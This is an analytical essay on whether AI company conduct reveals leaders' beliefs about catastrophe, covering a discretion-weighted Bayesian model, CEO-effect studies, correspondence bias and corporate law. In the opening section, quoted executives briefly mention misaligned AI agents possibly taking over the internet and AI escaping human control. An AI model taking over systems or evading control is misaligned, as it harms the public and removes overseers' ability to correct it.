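# Why a frontier AI company's conduct may not reflect its chief executive's beliefs about risk

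## The inference from a company's behaviour to its leader's beliefs

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general AI models. The main American examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Some of these companies' leaders and founders say publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, yet their companies keep training stronger models. Umoh (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that AI's leaders "fear the race they're trying to win".

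Many observers conclude from a company's conduct that its leaders do not believe their own warnings. This inference holds only to the extent that the leader decides what the company does. Directors, investors, suppliers of computing power, employees, rival firms, courts and governments all have some influence, and how much varies considerably from company to company.

### What the leaders have said

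At a summit in September 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%, by which he meant outcomes such as destabilised societies, threats to human existence and severe misuse (Mint, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). In late 2026 he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace" of improvement in AI models, and worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. In the sequel of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the ground that safe AI is possible, and added: "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He also rejected the idea that building AI is like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. The 25% therefore makes most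 sense as a forecast that people's choices can change.

Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, put the risk at 10% to 20% in March 2025 and stood by that estimate in an interview with The Economist in July 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* (2026). The July evidence is a little weaker than this suggests, because according to a Chinese report on Sina, *AI有20%的概率消灭人类！* (2026), the interviewer asked whether the risk was still 10% to 20% and Musk did not deny it. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet (2026) reported that at a conference in Los Angeles that September, he called the dangers serious and proposed that the leading companies test each other's models before release, but did not give a figure.

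Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on X on 30 November 2026 that "AI systems vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control"; NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) printed the post in full. *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay he published the same day with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". In September he had acknowledged to Fortune that AI might escape human control, and had written "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", a line quoted in Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. None of these statements includes a probability.

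Demis Hassabis does not offer one either. He co-founded Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and ran it as chief executive until August 2026, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). Asked for his "p(doom)", or probability of an AI catastrophe, he said only that it was not zero, according to the French article *Demis Hassabis parle de « Probabilité non nulle de désastre »*. In May 2026 he told an audience at Stanford that humanity had "little margin for error" and that the public was "right to be concerned", according to The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026). Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes a post in which he said the "direction is correct" in Amodei's September plan. On 1 December he called the regulation and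 governance of AI very important, according to Sina's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026).

Hassabis's reticence has annoyed people who fear a catastrophe. He wrote in a July 2026 essay that experts disagree about the risk. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom thezvi quotes in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, objected that the essay glossed over the size of the disagreement. Soares said one side puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 5% and the other at 50% or more.

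A charge of insincerity is easier to assess against Amodei and Musk, because each has stated a credence (the probability a person assigns to a claim) that their conduct might contradict. Altman and Hassabis have not, so an observer has to assume a number for them, and a leader who privately put the risk at 2% could honestly say most of the sentences quoted above.

### The inference set out in premises

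Put as an argument, the common reasoning looks like this:

1. Anyone who believed that AI had a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe would stop building it, or slow down.
2. The leader's company has neither stopped nor slowed down.
3. Therefore the leader does not believe it.

The argument is invalid as it stands. Its first premise is about a person and its second is about a company, so the conclusion needs a further premise that the company does what its leader wants it to do. People who make the inference rarely state that premise, perhaps because "Altman released a new model" and "OpenAI released a new model" mean the same thing in everyday talk.

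Both stated premises are also questionable. The second, that the company "has not slowed down", is no longer true of every company without qualification. On the whole, the frontier companies have sped up. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But, as that headline suggests, 2026 also brought several delays and withheld models.

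The first premise leaves out what the leader thinks stopping would achieve. The decision depends on the difference between the chance of catastrophe if the company carries on and the chance if it stops. Suppose a leader puts the first at 25% and the second at 30%, because less careful rivals would set the pace if the company stopped. That leader will carry on and still believe the warning. Amodei claims something similar when he writes that Anthropic, run as he intends, could make the overall risk lower than it would be if the company did not exist. This belief is convenient for the head of an AI company and may be wrong, but it is consistent with a high credence in catastrophe.

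Among published critics, Shakeel Hashim comes close to the inference. In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) described humanity as "about to be handed almost unimaginable power". Hashim replied in Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* that Amodei's proposals did not match the danger he described. Amodei expected powerful AI in a year or two, yet wanted lawmakers to start with transparency rules and leave binding ones for later. Hashim noted that California had taken almost three years after ChatGPT's launch to pass a transparency law. If Amodei really believes the danger is extreme, he asked, "why are his policy proposals so timid?" He also complained that Anthropic was taking investment from the sort of undemocratic countries Amodei warns about, and was reportedly preparing a stock market listing that would weaken its governance.

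Hashim complains that the mismatch makes it "all too easy" for others to dismiss Amodei's warnings, but he does not say that Amodei disbelieves them. The investment and the listing he cites are company actions, which involve many people. The timid proposals appear in an essay under Amodei's own name, and investors and directors have less influence over its wording. Pressures on Anthropic therefore explain the proposals' timidity less well, though they may explain some of it, since a chief executive also writes for the company's customers and regulators.

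The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar objection to the January essay. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he complained that Amodei grants AI might kill everyone, then "affirms his commitment to racing" and avoids calling for anything that would require sacrifice. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei holds the views he states, but objects to what Amodei does about them.

Some writers raise the charge that the warnings are a sales technique, then set it aside. The newsletter *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, by saanyaojha, calls it a "familiar critique" that Amodei stokes fear to protect his market position, and rejects it. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the readings of the September essay but chooses to take Amodei at his word. Anthropic's newly listed shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of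 the November essay, but one day's trading is weak evidence for the cynical reading. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* described the rise as a rebound from a slide the week before.

### From credence to conduct

Three steps separate a leader's beliefs from what the public sees, and the inference treats them as one. First, the leader's private credence about risk, along with much else, shapes a preferred policy, which is what the leader would have the company do if nobody else had a say. Second, the company reaches a decision. Third, outsiders observe some of the resulting conduct, meaning what the company does (training, releasing, delaying, spending, lobbying) as distinct from what its leader says.

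The policy a leader prefers depends on their values as well as their estimate of the risk, because two people who agree on a 15% risk of disaster may weigh cures, wealth and future generations quite differently. Musk, who accepts a risk of 10% to 20%, told an interviewer that he sometimes thinks "even if there was a stop button, we probably shouldn't press it", according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Believes Humans Will Lose Control In A Decade*. If he means it, he is a counterexample to the first premise, regardless of xAI's directors or investors.

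Everything that follows concerns the step from preferred policy to company decision. A constraint is anything that makes the company's decision differ from the one its chief executive would make alone, or that attaches a penalty to that choice. Managerial discretion is how far the chief executive's own preference decides what the company does. If discretion is complete, the missing premise of the inference is true and conduct shows what the leader wants. If there is none, the company would behave the same way whether its chief executive was terrified or complacent. Real cases fall in between, and a short probability calculation can show how quickly the evidence weakens as discretion shrinks.

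Hassabis told the Guardian that, had it been up to him, AI would have stayed in the laboratory longer and produced more scientific tools like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. When an interviewer asked him in February 2026 whether he could slow development to give researchers more time, he replied that his company could contribute but was only one participant among many, according to Malay Mail's *Google’s AI boss calls for urgent research into threats* (2026). Both remarks could come from a leader who would have preferred a different decision, or from one who is content with his company's decision and wants sympathy. They therefore cannot prove that he was constrained, and showing that would require evidence about who had the power to decide.

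Constraints can also push a company towards safety. Mowshowitz observes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's people sometimes find "their hands are forced" into doing the right thing or the wrong one. An outsider who excuses a leader's haste because of constraints therefore also has to treat restraint (giving up speed, revenue or a lead for the sake of safety) as weaker evidence of the leader's beliefs. A company may delay a model because its chief executive is frightened, or because a regulator or a large customer is frightened.

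### Who decides what, and what there is to decide

A corporation divides its decisions among several parties. The stockholders own it, and their main power is to vote for directors. The board of directors appoints the chief executive, can dismiss them, and approves the largest commitments, such as a merger or an issue of new shares. The chief executive runs the business day to day, which includes hiring senior staff, dividing researchers and computers among projects, and judging when a product is ready. A controlling stockholder is a person or firm with enough votes to choose a majority of the board. That usually takes more than half the votes, but less can be enough when the other holders are many and scattered. Shares alone don't give a controlling stockholder the right to manage the company, but the stockholder can replace the directors, who can replace the chief executive. When one person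 is both controlling stockholder and chief executive, little inside the company can block that person's decisions.

A chief executive may run only a division of a larger company. Hassabis held that title at DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, while Google had its own chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026) notes that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over the daily running of the laboratory, reports directly to Pichai. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, while Kavukcuoglu now oversees the development of Google's Gemini models, according to ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026). If a Gemini release in late 2026 is evidence of anyone's fears, it is therefore better evidence of Pichai's and Kavukcuoglu's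 than of Hassabis's.

Building and releasing a frontier model also involves several decisions. The developer first has to secure chips, electricity and data-centre space, often under contracts that run for years. Then comes pretraining, in which the model acquires its basic abilities from a very large body of data; UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes it as the most expensive and time-consuming stage. In further training, the developer teaches the model to follow instructions, work through long tasks and refuse certain requests. Testers check it for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems. The company's own staff often use the model first, and release to customers comes last, sometimes with restrictions or only to a selected few.

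A company can stop at any of these points and continue at the others. According to UA.News, Amodei's proposed law would require a risk assessment before each new training run, before a company uses a model internally and before it sells access. When Anthropic postponed a pretraining run in November 2026, smaller experiments continued. Outsiders can see releases clearly but know less about the earlier stages, which they learn about mostly through announcements and leaks. A release may also depend heavily on a chip contract signed two years earlier, when the chief executive may have thought the risk was smaller or had a different board.

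## How much a constrained decision can reveal

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. An observer multiplies the odds they first gave a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under that hypothesis than under its rival. A ratio of 10 is fairly strong evidence, while a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. For AI leaders, the rival hypotheses are that a chief executive is seriously worried about a catastrophe and that they are not, and the evidence is that the company kept building AI.

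### Adding discretion to the calculation

Suppose that with probability *d* the company does what its chief executive prefers, so that *d* is managerial discretion written as a number between 0 and 1. With probability 1 − *d* other people settle the matter, and they continue with probability *r*. Let *a* be the chance that a leader with a given credence would prefer to continue. Then:

P(continue | credence) = d × a + (1 − d) × r

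The left-hand side is the probability that the company continues, given what the leader believes. Belief affects the right-hand side only through *a*. The term (1 − *d*) × *r* is the same for a frightened leader and a complacent one, and it makes up more of the total as discretion shrinks. The two leaders' probabilities differ by *d* times the difference between their values of *a*, so halving discretion halves the difference in probability.

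The formula assumes that one side fully determines each decision, which is rarely true. A chief executive and a board may compromise on a launch date that neither quite wanted. The formula also treats *r* as unrelated to the leader's beliefs, which is wrong if the leader chose the constraint. It is still good enough to show how fast the evidence weakens.

This example uses invented numbers. A worried leader has a 30% chance of preferring to continue, since some worried leaders think that stopping would only hand the lead to a less careful rival. An unworried leader has a 95% chance of preferring to continue, as do the other people with a say. The observer starts out thinking that the leader is equally likely to be worried or unworried.

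If the leader has complete discretion, the company continues with probability 0.95 under an unworried leader and 0.30 under a worried one. Continuing is therefore evidence for "unworried" by 3.2 to 1, and the observer should lower the probability of "worried" from 50% to 24%. If discretion is only 0.3, a worried leader's company continues with probability 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.755, and an unworried leader's company still continues with probability 0.95. The ratio drops to 1.26 to 1, and the probability of "worried" falls only from 50% to 44%.

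| Discretion (*d*) | Chance of continuing, worried leader | Chance of continuing, unworried leader | Ratio in favour of "unworried" | Probability of "worried" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 3.2 | 24% |
| 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.95 | 2.2 | 31% |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.7 | 37% |
| 0.3 | 0.755 | 0.95 | 1.26 | 44% |
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 50% |

Few observers start at 50%. Someone who has read a leader's warnings and found them convincing might start out 80% confident that the leader is worried. Learning that the company continued should lower that confidence to 56% if the leader has complete discretion, but only to 76% if discretion is 0.3.

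The result is just as sensitive to *a*, about which outsiders know little. If 70% of worried leaders would prefer to continue, because they accept the argument about less careful rivals, continuing favours "unworried" by only 1.4 to 1 even when the leader decides everything. A critic who shows that a chief executive has full control of the company therefore also has to show that a worried person in that position would have wanted to stop.

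A delay can be strong evidence that the leader is worried. With discretion at 0.3, the company holds back with probability 0.245 under a worried leader and 0.05 under an unworried one. A delay is therefore 4.9 times as likely under a worried leader, and it raises the probability that the leader is worried to 83%. This is because, on these numbers, hardly anyone except a worried leader wants to hold back. If the other people involved are nervous too and would continue with probability only 0.2, the chance of a delay is 0.77 under a worried leader and 0.575 under an unworried one. The ratio falls to 1.3 to 1, and a delay raises the probability that the leader is worried to only 57%.

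In that nervous company, a decision to continue is more revealing than it was before, at 1.8 to 1 in favour of "unworried", because the company went ahead although most of the people around the leader wanted to stop. Conduct is most informative when it goes against what everybody else was pushing for. To interpret a postponed training run, an outsider needs to know what the company's directors, investors and customers were asking for at the time, and how hard they were pushing.

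### Why ten releases are not ten pieces of evidence

Critics can usually point to a long series of releases. If each release favours "unworried" by 1.26 to 1, an observer who starts at even odds and multiplies the ratios for ten releases gets about 10 to 1, and the probability of "worried" falls to 9%. A long series therefore seems to provide strong evidence, even though each release provides little.

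The multiplication is valid only if the releases are independent once the leader's beliefs are fixed, meaning that the leader has a 30% chance of prevailing each time, whatever happened before. A company's releases are not independent in this way, because the same directors, investors and contracts constrain each one. If those constraints were strong enough to override the chief executive in March, they are probably strong enough in June.

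At the opposite extreme, one fact about the company settles at the start whether the leader controls all ten decisions or none of them. There is a 70% chance that other people control them all, in which case the ten releases are equally likely whatever the leader thinks. The probability of ten releases is about 0.42 under a worried leader (0.3 × 0.30¹⁰ + 0.7 × 0.95¹⁰) and about 0.60 under an unworried one (0.95¹⁰). The ratio of 1.43 to 1 leaves "worried" at 41%. A hundred more releases would add almost no evidence, because with these numbers the ratio can never exceed 1/(1 − *d*), which is 1.43 when *d* is 0.3.

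Real companies fall between the extremes, since boards change and contracts expire. But some decisions that look separate are really one, because they all follow from the same long contract for computing power.

On the invented numbers, an observer can learn more from a single decision made after the constraint changes than from any number of earlier releases. If a founder gains firm control of the board and the company keeps exactly the same course, that decision favours "unworried" by up to 3.2 to 1.

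### How much chief executives affect ordinary companies

All of this depends on *d*. The closest research comes from economists and management scholars, who have argued for half a century about how much chief executives matter in ordinary large companies.

The term "managerial discretion", in the sense of an executive's latitude of action, goes back to a 1987 article by Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein. They wanted to reconcile the view that executives shape their companies with the view that habit and circumstance leave executives little to do. They argued that an executive's latitude varies with the industry, the organisation and the executive's own character, and that it ends where powerful people stop tolerating what the executive does. In *Managerial Discretion*, Haj Youssef, Christodoulou and Dassler sort the constraints into inertial, normative and environmental forces, which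 are roughly the company's own momentum, other people's expectations and outside conditions.

Hambrick and Finkelstein's framework does not give a value for *d*. A later empirical paper, *Top Management Team Tenure and Organizational Outcomes* (Finkelstein and Hambrick, 1989), examines how managers' time in office relates to a company's persistence with its strategy and its similarity to competitors. It treats discretion as altering the strength of those relationships. Boards are one of the things that reduce discretion. Ponomareva et al. (2019) describe a trade-off in which close control by directors curbs self-serving behaviour but also stops a company from using its managers' expertise.

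#### Following managers from one company to another

Economists have followed people who change jobs to separate managers' influence from that of their companies. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) tracked slightly over 500 top managers who had worked at two or more large American companies for at least three years each between 1969 and 1999. The sample covered about 600 companies and left out banks, insurers and utilities. If a company borrowed heavily while a manager was there, and the manager's next employer starts to do the same after the manager arrives, the pattern suggests a personal style.

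For each policy they estimated an equation of this form:

policy of a company in a given year = year effect + company effect + effect of its circumstances + manager effects + error

The company effect covers whatever is specific to the company and doesn't change over time, and the circumstances include cash flow and size. Bertrand and Schoar first estimated the equation without manager effects, then added them and measured how much the fit improved. They measured fit by adjusted R², the share of the variation that an equation accounts for, with a deduction for the number of terms in it.

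| Policy | Adjusted R² without managers | With chief executives | With all top managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital investment | 91% | 94% | 96% |
| Research and development | 78% | 79% | 83% |
| Dividends | 65% | 71% | 72% |
| Borrowing | 39% | 39% | 41% |
| Number of acquisitions | 25% | 28% | 36% |

Averaged over all the policies, including managers improved the fit by a little more than four percentage points. Research and development is the policy closest to training frontier models, and there chief executives added one point, while finance chiefs and other senior managers together added four. Most of the improvement for acquisitions also came from managers below the chief executive, especially division heads and chief operating officers. Differences between individual managers can still be large when the gain in fit is small. Going from a manager at the 25th percentile to one at the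 75th raised the ratio of capital spending to assets by 0.20, in a sample where the average was about 0.30.

Bertrand and Schoar also tested whether a manager's style carries over from one company to the next. Each extra unit of research spending associated with a manager at the first company was associated with 0.65 of a unit at the second. When they repeated the test as if each manager had joined the second company three years earlier, the figure dropped to 0.09. Most of the change in policy therefore came after the manager arrived, as one would expect if the manager had caused it.

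It could also arise if the board had decided on a new policy and waited for the right person to carry it out. Companies do not hire managers at random, and Bertrand and Schoar wrote that they were not trying to estimate a causal effect. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, came closer to estimating one by looking at exogenous departures, which are those not caused by the company's own situation. If chief executives impose personal styles, policy should change by an unusual amount after such a departure, because the successor has a different style. They found no unusually large changes. They did find large changes after other departures, and larger ones where the company probably had more candidates to choose from. They concluded that managers' styles may well have effects, but that the board anticipates those effects when it appoints someone, and that managers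 do not carry a style from employer to employer.

The board's choice of chief executive complicates the inference from conduct to beliefs. A board that wants to race will look for a chief executive who is not too frightened to race. The company's conduct would then match the chief executive's beliefs even if the chief executive had almost no discretion, because the board chose someone whose beliefs suited the conduct it wanted. The formula leaves out this effect, which matters more for a hired manager than for a founder, who was there before most of the directors.

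In *Revisiting managerial "style"*, Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023) repeated Bertrand and Schoar's analysis and got generally weaker results. They then repeated it with managers randomly assigned to companies where they had never worked. Managers should have no effect on a company they never joined, yet the scrambled data gave results about as strong as the real data. Much of the managers' apparent influence may therefore be a product of the method, since an equation with hundreds of extra terms will fit patterns in almost any data.

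*A critical assessment of the two-way fixed-effects model for firm-level dependent variables* (Carow, 2024) partly defends the approach. Carow ran simulations in which managers really did influence their companies, and showed that the scrambling test can miss that influence when few people change jobs. He recommends checking beforehand how sensitive the test is for each dataset. He also found that the usual method underestimates individual effects, more so when a company has many managers in the sample at once. The errors run in opposite directions, so we can't simply mark down the 2003 figures. Economists still use the approach. In *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020) applied it to how strongly a company's fortunes move with the overall market, and again found that individual managers matter.

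#### Luck and the chief executive effect

Management scholars have mostly studied profits. They define the "chief executive effect" as the share of the variation in companies' performance that is associated with who the chief executive is, after accounting for differences between years, industries and companies. Most estimates are near 15%.

Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, argued that much of the measured effect of chief executives on company performance is luck. He used figures for the 1,500 largest American companies from 1993 to 2012 (Carrier Management, 2015). A typical chief executive has only five or six years of results in such data, too few for good and bad luck to cancel out, so the standard method counts the remaining luck as part of the executive's effect. Fitza measured an effect of 17.7%. He then replaced every company's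 return on assets with a random number and ran the same analysis 100 times. Chief executives could not have influenced the random numbers, but the analysis still produced an average effect of 13.3%. He concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% was clearly distinguishable from chance.

Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, rebuilt his data and got much the same raw figures, 18.0% for the real profits and 11.0% for the random ones. They objected that he had used plain R², which never falls when an analyst adds terms, even useless ones. Adjusted R² gave an effect of 13.0% for the real data and zero for the random data. They then used multilevel modelling, which accounts for the grouping of years under chief executives, chief executives under companies and companies under industries. This gave 21.8% for the real data and 0.1% for the random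 data. They also noted that the older method's results depend heavily on the order in which factors are entered, since entering chief executives before the other factors raised their share to 52.8%.

Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about how chance affects companies, the effect of chief executives is almost indistinguishable from luck whichever method is used. Hambrick and Quigley (2014), in *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance*, attributed about 38% of the variation in return on assets to chief executives. Quigley and Graffin have the stronger argument on the narrow statistical question, since a method that finds no effect in random numbers is preferable to one that finds an effect of 13%. But published estimates that range from almost nothing to 38% are a poor basis for choosing a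 value of *d*. Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle compared 2,687 chief executives with 11,501 other senior managers and found that the other managers also had important effects on performance, though smaller ones.

### What the averages mean for founder-led AI companies

These percentages measure how much companies differ according to who runs them. They are not estimates of *d*, so it would be a mistake to put 0.15 or 0.22 into the formula. If every chief executive in an industry had absolute power and wanted to expand as fast as possible, the companies would all behave alike, and a statistician would find no effect of chief executives even though *d* was 1 at every company. So if all the frontier companies are racing, their leaders may be powerless, or they may have power and agree with each other.

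Profits are also an indirect measure of decisions. A skilled chief executive can raise profits while wanting the same things as their predecessor, and one who gets exactly the policy they wanted can still lose money on it. Fitza's argument about luck therefore weakens claims about performance more than claims about conduct, because luck has a large influence on whether a new model makes money and much less on whether the company decides to train it.

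Founders are mostly missing from the data. Bertrand and Schoar could not estimate an effect for anyone who stayed at one company, because they could not separate that person's influence from the company's own character. Fitza, and later Quigley and Graffin, dropped every company that had only one chief executive during the period. Both kinds of study would leave out Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg has run since he founded it, even though it is large and listed. They would also leave out Anthropic, which Amodei has led from the beginning.

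Founders may well have more discretion than the average manager in these samples. A founder has usually hired the senior staff and raised the first money, and many employees joined because of the founder's ideas. Lasting traits that a statistician would attribute to the company may therefore be the founder's old preferences. In that case, the company's conduct is evidence of what the founder believed years ago, when its habits formed, as well as what the founder believes now.

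Theory also gives a reason to expect larger effects in a field like AI. *Managerial Style and Attention*, by Dessein and Santos, models managers who cannot attend to everything. In a complex environment, each manager concentrates on what they already understand best, so small differences in expertise can produce very different companies. In a simpler environment, the same mechanism makes companies more alike. Frontier AI looks complex by any ordinary standard, but the model is about expertise and does not directly cover fear of a catastrophe.

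However, few ordinary companies need as much outside money or computing power as a frontier developer, and the suppliers have some influence over what the developer does next. Hambrick and Finkelstein's framework is more useful here than any average because it considers what a particular company's industry allows, how the company's structure limits its chief executive, and what sort of person the chief executive is.

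The studies do support the general conclusion that discretion varies by type of decision, even within a company. In Bertrand and Schoar's data, accounting for who the chief executive was explained six more percentage points of the variation in dividends but no more of the variation in borrowing. An AI company's leader may likewise have nearly full control over the wording of an essay, a good deal over which research team gets more computers, and rather little over whether to honour a contract for data centres. An outsider who is unsure of *d* for a decision can try a range of values. In the invented example, as *d* rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the probability that the leader is worried falls from 44% to 31%. Both figures are meaningfully below the initial 50%, but they fall far short of showing that the leader does not believe the warnings.

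### How people read behaviour they know to be constrained

Observers of AI companies usually judge by impression, without writing down a value for *d*, and an old line of experiments suggests that such impressions make too little allowance for constraint. In *The Attribution of Attitudes*, Jones and Harris (1967) gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay either defending or attacking Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly written by another student for an examination. They told some readers that the writer had been free to choose a side, and the rest that the course instructor had assigned it. The readers then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him).

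When writers chose their side freely, readers rated the writer of a favourable essay at 59.6 and the writer of a hostile one at 17.4. When an instructor assigns the side, it should be little or no evidence of what the writer thinks (*d* is close to zero and the likelihood ratio close to 1), so the two ratings should have been about equal. Instead, they were 44.1 and 22.9. Readers made some allowance for the assignment, but only enough to halve the gap.

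Jones and Harris suspected that some readers had not paid attention or had not believed the story, so they changed the setting to a college debate, where people often argue for positions they do not hold. The gap was 34.8 points when debaters chose their side and 17.6 when the side was assigned, again about half as large. Readers knew that the assigned debaters had little freedom. In the basic version, those who read an assigned speech in favour of Castro rated the writer's choice at 2.08 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Some readers first wrote a speech on an assigned side, but this made no systematic difference to their estimates.

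The third experiment used tape recordings of speeches for and against racial segregation, by speakers with northern or southern accents. This time listeners could tell from the recording that the speaker had been given a list of ready-made arguments, which made a fluent speech weaker evidence of what he believed. They still inferred much about the speaker's views from assigned speeches. For a northern speaker, the gap between the views listeners attributed to him after a speech for segregation and after one against it was 52 points on a 90-point range when he had a choice of side and 30 when he did not.

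Some of this inference may be legitimate. Jones and Harris pointed out that the students could have refused, and that even an assigned writer decides which arguments to use and how much effort to put into them. A persuasive defence of Castro may show that the writer had met such arguments before and liked them. Jones and Harris still concluded that people infer more from constrained behaviour than a rational analysis would support, and that "behavior does engulf the field". They also suggested, as a hypothesis for later work, that the distortion grows as the constraints get tighter.

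Readers disagreed most about the writers who had been told to defend Castro. Some took the essay almost at face value and others ignored it almost completely. In the debate experiment, readers who had not first written a speech themselves appeared to rely on their own opinions, since their views of Castro correlated at 0.93 with the views they attributed to the assigned defender. That group had only seven people, so the figure is uncertain, and the pattern disappeared among readers who had written a speech first. If the pattern is real, two people watching the same AI company act under pressure could reach opposite conclusions about its leader's beliefs, each close to their own view of the risk.

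Psychologists call this tendency correspondence bias. Carleton College's *Factors Possibly Contributing to Findings of Correspondence Bias* reports that researchers have reproduced it with Jones and Harris's design for over 30 years, but lists several qualifications. Most participants were American college students, many in introductory psychology courses. The results may depend on the attitude in question, how the experimenter restricts the writer's choice, and what participants think the experiment is for. People may also start from the position they have just read and not move far enough from it, and correcting a first impression of someone's character takes mental effort.

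A chief executive has far more freedom than a student writing an assigned essay, so some inference from conduct is reasonable. We also can't use the size of the bias in a 1960s laboratory to estimate its size among journalists who have followed a company for years. But the experiments do give a reason to suspect that people usually allow too little for constraint.

People do not always take freely chosen behaviour at face value, either. In a 1973 experiment, *Attitude Change and Attitude Attribution*, each observer watched another person do a dull task and then behave insincerely, and guessed how much that person had enjoyed the task. Observers attributed the least enjoyment to the people with the most choice, although existing theories implied that they would believe the behaviour more when the person had a choice. The observers had seen how dull the task was, whereas readers of the Castro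 essays could not see the writer's private opinions.

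## What the law requires of directors and officers

American corporate law gives only limited support to the claim, sometimes made by defenders of AI executives, that a chief executive must maximise profit and so could not slow down even if frightened. Directors of an ordinary corporation must aim to benefit its stockholders, but judges largely leave them to decide how. Anthropic and OpenAI have also chosen a legal form in which stockholders' profit is only one of several aims. If the law did oblige chief executives to maximise profit, *d* would be close to zero for any expensive safety measure, and a company's decision to carry on would reveal almost nothing about its leader.

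These duties come from the law of the state where a company is incorporated, wherever its offices are. Most large listed American companies are incorporated in Delaware, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* Delaware's Court of Chancery decides corporate disputes without a jury, and appeals go to the Delaware Supreme Court.

### Care, loyalty and business judgment

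Directors and officers owe fiduciary duties to the corporation and its stockholders. The duty of care requires them to gather and weigh the important information reasonably available before they decide. A director who approved a model's release without asking what the safety tests had found might breach this duty. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and put the corporation's interests ahead of their own, so a director who blocked the release to protect his shares in a rival would breach it. In Gantler v. Stephens (2009), the Delaware Supreme Court held that officers, who include the chief executive, owe the same duties as directors.

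Judges rarely second-guess business decisions. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed their decision served the company. A stockholder who sues has to rebut that presumption, for example by showing a conflict of interest or gross negligence, which in corporate law is close to recklessness (Mondaq, *Delaware Court Of Chancery Addresses Whether Revlon Applies To PBCs*). If the stockholder fails, the court upholds the decision unless it was waste, a bargain so one-sided that no sensible businessperson would make it.

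An Illinois case, Shlensky v. Wrigley (1968), shows how lenient judges can be. Philip Wrigley, president of the Chicago Cubs baseball team, refused to install lights at its ground, although every other major-league team played at night. A stockholder sued, alleging that Wrigley cared more about the neighbourhood, and about his belief that baseball was a daytime sport, than about the team's losses. The appeal court dismissed the suit because the stockholder had not alleged fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest. The judges themselves suggested that protecting the neighbourhood could make financial sense, because its decline might eventually keep spectators away.

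Judges are stricter when a company is for sale. Since Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes (1986), a Delaware board that has decided to sell control of an ordinary corporation must seek the best price reasonably available. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, applied this reasoning to Musk's purchase of Twitter. He said the offer was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that refusing it would have breached their duties, even if they had distrusted Musk as an owner. That may overstate the law a little, since in Airgas (2011) the Court of Chancery let a board hold out against a hostile bid. But the Airgas directors thought the price was too low, while Twitter's directors, on Gadinis's account, would have known the offer was generous.

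Directors often win even in a sale. In November 2025 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit over the sale of Paratek, a drug company. The judge applied the lenient business judgment standard because a fully informed majority of disinterested stockholders had approved the deal, according to EIN Presswire's *Delaware Court Applies Corwin to Dismiss Fiduciary Duty Claims*. In any case, the duty to get the best price applies when control of a company changes hands, so postponing a training run does not trigger it.

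### What eBay v. Newmark forbade

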